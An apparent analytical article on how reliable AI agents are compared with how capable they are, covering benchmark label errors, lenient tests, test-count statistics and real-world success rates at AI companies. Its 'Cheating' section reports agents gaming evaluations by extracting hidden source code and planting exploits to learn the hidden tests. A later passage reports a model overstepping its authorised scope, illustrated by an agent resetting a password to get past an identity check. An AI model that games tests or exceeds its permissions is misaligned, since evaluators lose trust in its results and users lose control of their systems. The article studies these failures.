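The paper's main finding, that reliability has improved much less than capability, depends partly on how the overall score combines the metrics. Consistency, predictability and robustness each count for a third, and the paper reports safety separately. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its normal accuracy, and an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks has little accuracy to lose. On τ-bench, Haiku scored 0.98 for robustness and GPT-5.5 scored 0.97. Robustness was therefore near its maximum from the start, which flattens the trend in the overall score.

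Critics could also object that the score penalises harmless variation. Two thirds of the consistency score concerns the agent's actions and costs, so an agent that looks up the order before the returns policy on one run and after it on another loses points even if both refunds are correct. The researchers reply that auditors need a repeatable procedure, and that users who don't care about this can leave the metric out. Scoring only the outcome changes GPT-5.5's consistency score by about 0.01 on either benchmark, but it raises Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on GAIA from 0.75 to 0.84, so the objection has some force for particular models.

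The evidence is narrow because it comes from two benchmarks, each run with only one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it). The GAIA harness had serious faults until the final version. Agents could find the answers in a file or in online copies of the benchmark, and they failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The Excel failures would have recurred on every run and counted as consistent behaviour. The researchers have fixed these problems and plan to test other harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

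METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 and the original τ-bench scores for GPT-4o also suggest that agents fail repeatedly on some tasks and unpredictably on others, but neither set of results tests the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. In their survey, Pan and colleagues adopt the four parts and add two for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, namely whether the agent can recover from failures and whether people can govern it. They also warn that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences on 26 tasks.

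### Does enough accuracy make the question go away?

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so sufficiently capable models might need no separate work on reliability. The paper's appendix accepts this at 100% accuracy but calls it practically vacuous. Current models are far from 100%, and the paper expects them to stay far from it because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

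That answer works better for benchmarks than for a shop, whose refunds don't get harder when someone publishes a harder test. On a fixed mix of work, accuracy can approach 100%, and inconsistency becomes small before accuracy gets there. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96, however the failures are distributed. The remaining question is whether the shop can bear the cost of ten unpredictable failures a day.

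Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a more useful reply in *New Paper*, their blog post about the study. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they don't believe agents based on language models are on track to reach that. They say they chose their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

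They also explain how they could be wrong about speed. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because, as in Karpathy's march of nines, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability (1 minus the overall score) to be about as hard as the one before.

Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, unreliability fell from 0.30 to 0.11 on τ-bench and from 0.31 to 0.21 on GAIA. By a rough estimate, a tenfold cut at those rates would take about five years on τ-bench and more than twelve on GAIA. The ordinary failure rate on the same tasks fell faster, at a pace that would cut it tenfold in about three and a half years on τ-bench and nearly six on GAIA. Reliability therefore improved more slowly than accuracy, and the gap was wider on GAIA, the open-ended benchmark.

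These rates are unstable because they depend on two models from different companies. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, released just over four months apart, unreliability on τ-bench fell from 0.19 to 0.11, a pace that would cut it tenfold in less than two years. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will raise all of these measures together or developers will have to work on each one separately. So far calibration and rule-keeping have improved far more than consistency, and the researchers suspect that developers deliberately trained for those two.

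## Why the last few per cent are hard to measure

Fewer than 100 test runs of each agent are enough to distinguish a 40% failure rate from a 20% one, but distinguishing 1% from 0.1% is much harder. The answer keys may contain more mistakes than the agent makes, and a benchmark with a few hundred tasks is too small for rare failures to show up. Both problems can distort the measured failure rate and the shape of its decline.

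### A false plateau

Label noise means errors in a benchmark's answer keys, tests or instructions that mark correct work wrong or wrong work correct. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on old cases, and a share *e* of the recorded answers is wrong in a way that flips the verdict. An agent with a true failure rate *F* then appears to fail at the rate

$$F_\text{seen} = F(1-e) + (1-F)\,e = e + F(1-2e).$$

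| True failure rate | Apparent rate, 1% of keys flipped | Apparent rate, 5% of keys flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Suppose an agent's true failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, and eventually to 0.01%. If 5% of the benchmark's answer keys are flipped, so that right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers right, its measured failure rate drops from 14% to 5.9% and then stays near 5%. A gap that is closing smoothly therefore looks like a tail that has levelled off.

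The shop could solve the equation for *F*, but only if it knew *e* almost exactly. An apparent rate of 5.9% means a true rate of 2.1% if 4% of the keys are flipped, 1% if 5% are, and 0.4% if 5.5% are.

A 5% error rate is realistic for an automatic grader. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit office documents, reports a manual check of 128 automatic verdicts. Six of them (4.7%) were wrong, three of which were false passes and three false failures.

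Some grading errors are random. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the grading model for MCP-Atlas, a 500-task benchmark, score identical answers twice, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. Repeated scoring can average out these errors. Without it, a 5% rate of random grading errors raises the number of runs needed to tell an agent that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.1% of the time from about 1,000 per agent to about 12,000. A wrong answer key is worse because it fails the same correct answer every time, so repeated scoring doesn't help.

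### How faulty the keys are

Narayanan and colleagues left 24 faulty τ-bench airline tasks out of their study, relying on a manual check of all 50 by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon. Nearly every agent scored higher on the other 26. Reviewers don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four separate attempts to find them, two by people and two by models. The scores in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) imply a list of 19 faulty tasks.

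Removing those 19 faulty tasks raised the success rate of a simple GPT-4o agent from 40% to 52%, and its chance of five successes in a row from 18% to 29%. The faulty tasks had made the agent look worse than it was, but it still failed at least once in five attempts on most of the remaining tasks.

Bad tests may also have produced a plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each task has hidden tests that a fix must pass, and three experts reviewed every task before the set's release in 2024. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most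 of the flawed tests required details that the task description did not specify. For example, one imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer with a correct fix had no reason to choose.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't guess the missing details would have scored about 84%. Relative to that ceiling, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% cut the failure rate on sound tasks from about 10% to 3%, an improvement of half a nine in six months.

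That calculation may greatly understate the failure rate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the release notes for the fix. If a model scoring 80.9% also passed 31 flawed tasks, it failed about 11% of the sound ones rather than 3%.

OpenAI switched to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

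The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI found broken had all been unsolvable, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed many of them. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

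Even benchmarks written by experts contain errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked, many of them hard enough to occupy a researcher for hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count: 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Someone could therefore have used the faulty version to choose between two models without much harm, but not to estimate how many failures remained.

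### Real failures among the bad labels

Once scores on a benchmark reach about 95%, researchers tend to attribute the remaining errors to noise and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was justified. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer keys, removed ambiguous questions, and called the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks.

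Bad questions accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on the slightly harder GSM8K. The rest were real mistakes. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, still got two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong, and five of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to.

Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still instructive. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the correct answer, 737, then rounded it up to 738 because nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. Hardly anyone listing failure types in advance would have included prime answers. The researchers found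 the pattern because they examined individual failures instead of dismissing them as noise.

Their method can't detect every bad key. If all the models agree with a wrong answer, nobody inspects the question.

### Tests that pass wrong work

The noise discussed so far mostly makes agents look worse than they are, but lenient tests make them look better. If a test misses a constant share *m* of failures, a true failure rate of $F$ appears as $F(1-m)$, so the curve keeps its shape but sits too low.

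A long tail doesn't show up in test scores when the tests catch common failures but miss rare ones. Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 refunds wrong. Nine are for the wrong amount, which the test checks, and one goes to the wrong card, which it doesn't. A new version that gets every amount right scores 100% but still sends 1% of refunds to the wrong card.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps by running attempts whose correctness they already knew. A sound test should accept the reference solution and a harmless variation on it. It should reject an agent that does nothing, and also a near-miss, which leaves out one step or gets one value slightly wrong. They tried this on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench:

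- On 89 tasks, the test gave the right verdict every time.
- On 33, it rejected the agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. On average it caught only 53% of them.
- On the other 24, all airline tasks, the reference solution left the database unchanged, so doing nothing passed the main check. On 23 of these it earned full marks.

Even DeepSWE, whose hand-written tests were judged the best of those examined, gave full marks on 36 of 106 tasks to a correct solution after one block of its changes was removed. In another benchmark, an agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" without losing marks.

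Zhang and colleagues found that official tests err mostly on the lenient side, whereas OpenAI's first audit found mainly tests that were too strict. The findings probably differ because OpenAI started from problems that its model often failed, where strict tests are bound to turn up, while Zhang and colleagues constructed wrong solutions and checked which ones passed. An audit that starts from failures will tend to raise scores and miss the tail of wrong solutions that lenient tests accept.

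### Cheating

An agent can also exploit weak tests on purpose. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, without solving any tasks. It worked because the agent's code could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

In June 2026 cheating made one of the most closely watched measurements of AI agents, METR's time horizon, almost meaningless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run on its software tasks with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these runs.

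| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

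Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for someone who wants the work done, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Any cheating that METR misses still counts as a success. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers check them, which helps explain why an evaluation that should take about a day takes one to two weeks.

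### How many clean runs are enough

Even with perfect answer keys, a small test can't establish high reliability. If an agent fails with probability *F* on each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

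An agent that completed all 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite would have shown only that its failure rate was below 1.3%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.99% takes 30,000. If the agent fails once, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs, and if it fails twice, 6,300. An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so in practice an agent must be considerably more reliable than the target to show that it meets it.

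METR ran the agent six times on each of the 228 tasks, but these 1,368 runs are not independent. Repeating the tasks measures how consistently the agent performs on them and provides little evidence about situations outside the suite, where rare types of failure are likely to occur.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million, but those miles were spread across many software versions.

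Some software has to be more reliable than testing can show. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, as Narayanan and colleagues note. By the 3/*n* rule, testing a program to that standard would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability of life-critical software at such levels. They found that models of reliability growth still required enormous amounts of testing. So did running several separately written programs side by side, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which takes just as much testing. An agent at a returns desk doesn't need to be nearly this reliable, but the same limit applies to anyone who wants to give an agent control of something dangerous.

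### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are the scarcest, and they now determine the estimates for leading models. The tasks in METR's original suite took people from one second to 16 hours, but only 14 of the 170 took eight hours or more. The January 2026 update raised that number to 31. An agent that solved all 31 could still fail 9% of such work. METR had to estimate the length of about 24 of the original 170 tasks because it had no successful human attempt to time.

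The 71-hour and 270-hour figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far longer than any task in the original suite. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR's November suite adds longer tasks, but each is expensive to write, time and score.

Broken short tasks can also look like a persistent tail. A strong model should complete nearly all short tasks, so when a faulty test fails it on one, the fitted curve of success against task length becomes flatter, as it would if the tail were real. METR saw the link between length and success weaken on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as models neared the top of the scale. It proposed further analysis to check whether label noise was the cause.

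### What better measurement costs

Cleaning a benchmark takes a lot of skilled labour. Five reviews of each flagged SWE-bench Pro task make 1,430 in total. If each review took two hours at $100 an hour (both figures are guesses), they would cost $286,000. About 500 sound tasks would remain, enough to show a failure rate below 0.6%.

Removing faulty tasks also makes small benchmarks smaller. A perfect score on the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks shows only that the failure rate is below 11%. The corrected FrontierMath has 43 problems in its hardest tier, two of which are public. A perfect score on the other 41 would still allow a failure rate of up to 7%.

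Agents can do part of the reviewing. OpenAI's investigator agents found most of the problems that engineers did, but they were weakest at spotting lenient tests. They named these as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. Having agents write the tests as well is less promising so far. Verifiers from Zhang and colleagues' tool accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, which would create a much higher false plateau in the measured failure rate than the one they were meant to remove.

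A company can also measure its agent while it is in use. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop has 3,000 cases in three days and 30,000 in a month, but a clerk has to check them. At five minutes each, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours, which is more than a clerk works in a year, and the clerk has to make fewer mistakes than the agent. Showing 99.999% reliability would take 300 days of refunds, and by then the shop would probably have moved to a newer model and have to start again.

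Testing known difficulties separately takes far fewer trials than testing randomly chosen cases. Suppose one refund in 1,000 involves two cards. If the agent handles 300 simulated two-card refunds without an error, it fails on fewer than 1% of them, so they add less than 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Establishing the same limit with randomly chosen refunds would take 300,000 of them. Separate testing works only for difficulties that somebody has thought to list, and only if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

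## What happens in real work

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing how often those agents finish the work staff give them. These figures help check METR's benchmark trend because the tasks come from people who need the results. Some tasks are vague or impossible, or involve broken tools, which are problems that benchmark designers try to remove.

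### OpenAI's own tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI described how it measures success. It uses an AI classifier to determine whether the agent succeeded, and it sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. METR mostly times real people instead. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could raise the success rate if those tasks tended to go badly.

The September figures included tasks in which a human had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's November update measures how often agents complete tasks on their own. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46%.

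The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a gain of only about 0.15 nines. Failure rates this high can't fall tenfold quickly, so the odds of success are a better guide to speed, and they grew 2.9-fold. If that pace continued, agents would complete 90% of such tasks after another 16 months and 99% after 32. Each further nine would take about 15 months, close to the 14 months that METR's November doubling time implies.

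Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same update.

| Task | Share that agents complete on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
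| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. This order fits poorly with the theory that agents become reliable first where a program can check the result, because programs can test code far more easily than they can judge a status report. The coding tasks may be harder, or prose may pass the classifier more easily. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

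Researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). About two thirds ran at least four agents at once at their busiest. A researcher who can recognise and discard bad results can benefit even from an agent that succeeds only about half the time.

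### Naam's comparison

The writer and investor Ramez Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He thinks these figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. The Google figure draws on a chart that the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or unsolvable requests and by faults in the agents' tools.

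Naam compares these lengths with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with each additional five points. Forecasters can therefore estimate a new model's unmeasured horizon from its ECI score. Naam finds that such estimates are nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real figure.

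Part of the discrepancy comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's 16 minutes is about a fifteenth of that. The comparison is loose because Mythos is Anthropic's model, while OpenAI's researchers use their own company's models.

Another part of the gap comes from a difference in whose working time is measured, because METR's task lengths reflect newcomers to a project and OpenAI's may reflect its own researchers. Naam acknowledges that METR knew of this difference and that estimates put it as high as tenfold. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, which messier work and missing workplace knowledge could plausibly explain.

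If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam accepts this kind of arithmetic but argues that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

### Whether the gap is growing

The success rates OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough test. If success follows METR's logistic curve and the typical task in each band lies at its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), two success rates are enough to determine the slope and both horizons.

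| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this reconstruction, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, whereas METR's pace would have nearly quadrupled it. Naam's claim therefore looks right at 80% success and much weaker at 50%. The slope also flattened, as it would in a persistent tail.

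However, this result is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the slope would have stayed at 0.69, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, and the gap would hardly have grown. A worse result on long tasks gives a longer 80% horizon here because it makes the curve steeper, and the curve extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Including success rates on short tasks would make the fit less sensitive, though it would still depend on the classifier and the estimated times.

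The mix of tasks also changed. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae. In its September post, OpenAI had noted a marked rise in technical help and the monitoring of runs, the two tasks that agents now do best. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of a workload, and the rest was code for running models, average success would rise by 11 points even if the agents didn't improve.

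A different kind of selection can hide improvement in the agents. The same post says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If a shop trusts its refund agent with ordinary returns and starts sending it exchanges, which are harder, the agent's overall success rate may fall even though it has improved at both. Adjusting for estimated task length only partly corrects for this, because two jobs that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. To find out which selection effect is larger, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of past requests.

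Forecasters had anticipated some of Naam's criticism. He credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ significantly, though he estimates that its original scenario overstates real task lengths more than 100-fold. The *AI 2027* team has since revised its forecasts. The criticism applies better to people who assume that a benchmark horizon describes hours of ordinary work. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's version of the index that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

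### METR's study of Anthropic

A company's research can speed up even while its agents fail at much of what they attempt. METR examined this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

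The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

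Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be only about twice as productive. That would happen if staff did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed.

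Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

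The acceleration may also be smaller than it appears. METR notes that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's apparent speed-up came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

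The study still complicates Naam's case against the forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a doubling of research speed is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The scenario could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 about the length of tasks agents complete reliably, and also too cautious about how much agents speed up research. If research stayed twice as fast, each additional nine of reliability on well-specified tasks would take roughly half as long. We would still not know whether later nines take longer than earlier ones, or whether messy tasks improve at the same rate.

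Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although agents have automated some components of the work. Google's models may be part of the reason. Zvi, in his own *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model a substantial advance for Google but would still choose OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Freelance projects, code and documents

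Independent tests show that an agent's work can look finished and still be far from what a customer would accept. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

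When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Based on its curve on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 would have had an expected success rate of about 28% on a job of the median length. The scores are a year old and predate the jump in coding agents that Karpathy described. Many of the projects also involve video or 3D models, and agents built around text are weak at both. The index is therefore more useful for seeing how much performance varies between kinds of work than for judging how well an agent would do at a returns desk.

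In early 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been good enough to merge. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness by having them also review human-written changes that the projects had accepted, of which they approved only 68%.

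If a model passes the tests on 80% of problems but half of those solutions are unacceptable, its failure rate is 60% instead of 20%, a loss of about half a nine of reliability. However, the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. Some rejected changes probably needed only small repairs. The changes also came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, so the share of passing solutions that are unacceptable may have changed.

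In April 2026, Microsoft Research tested whether a model can edit a document many times without damaging it. The researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into files by category and then merging them. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so a program can measure the damage without a separate answer key. The tests covered 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation.

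After 20 such steps, even the best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. That would be a loss of about 1.4% per step if the damage accumulated evenly, but most of it came from occasional severe errors, which the models did not report. To preserve 99% of a document over 20 steps, a model would have to cut its average loss per step to 0.05%, an improvement of almost one and a half nines. Giving the models tools for working with files didn't help, and the damage was worse in longer documents.

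An office worker would rarely split and remerge the same ledger ten times, so the test is harsher than most editing jobs. A person might also notice the damage after the first bad step. But someone who delegates the whole sequence and reads only the final document could easily miss a deleted row.

### Severe failures in an average

All of these measures count every failure equally, but a single severe failure can do more harm than all the others combined. Suppose the refund agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, at a cost of $50, and exposes the customer database once in a million refunds, at a cost of $5 million. On average, the ordinary mistakes cost the shop 50 cents per refund, and the leaks cost $5. At 1,000 refunds a day, a leak would happen about once every three years, so a normal trial would almost certainly end before the first one.

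According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent leaves its authorised scope when it uses systems, data or powers it has no permission to use. A refund agent might do this by changing a customer's password to get past a stalled identity check, even if it then pays the correct refund.

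This failure can delay a product regardless of its average success rate. More capable agents may also have more ways to exceed their permissions, so getting better at ordinary tasks doesn't necessarily make them better at staying within those permissions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, about seven weeks after news of the decision. Training may have made the newer model better at keeping to its permissions, or OpenAI may have restricted what it can reach, which can make a release acceptable without making the agent more reliable.

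## Agents that do not learn on the job

Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from knowledge that exists in only one workplace. An employee learns it over some months, but an agent mostly doesn't, because its model starts each session with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The refund agent in the simple model never repeated a mistake after someone corrected it, but a deployed agent can make the same mistake every day.

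### Patel's argument

Patel described the problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting. A model also improved when he rewrote its paragraphs and explained why, but it lost the improvement when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions.

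Karpathy agrees with this diagnosis. He told Patel that people seem to distil the day's experience into their brains while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent process.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a separate training pipeline for every small task in every lab.

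### Failures that belong to one workplace

Suppose the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong. Eight points come from general weaknesses, such as misreading a policy. The other two come from things peculiar to this shop: the warehouse records exchanges as returns, and one wholesale customer has 60 days to send goods back instead of 30. If central training cuts the general failures tenfold each year and never touches the local ones, the failure rate after *t* years is

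$$F(t) = 8\% \cdot 10^{-t} + 2\%.$$

The agent's failure rate falls to 2.8% after one year and 2.08% after two, then stays just above 2%. On a benchmark without local rules, the same agent would fail only 0.08% of the time after two years.

Unlike the agent, a new clerk would learn from these failures. Suppose the local 2% of refunds depend on 40 rules, each of which matters in one refund in 2,000, and the clerk gets each rule wrong only once. At 100 refunds a day, the clerk's local failures would fall to about 0.7% of refunds after 20 working days and 0.01% after 100.

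The wholesale customer's 60 days may come up every week at this shop and nowhere else, so the model's developer won't find the failure by running more tests. The shop would see a persistent tail of failures even if every general failure disappeared on schedule.

### What companies use instead

The simplest substitute for learning on the job is a long context, which lets a model read more text while it works. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of one) of training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much.

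The context preserves details well but fills up. If the record of one refund takes 2,000 tokens, a million-token context holds 500 refunds, which is half a day's work at the shop. But one corrected example of each of the 40 local rules would take only 80,000 tokens, so the shop could keep them all in the context if somebody noticed each mistake and saved the right record.

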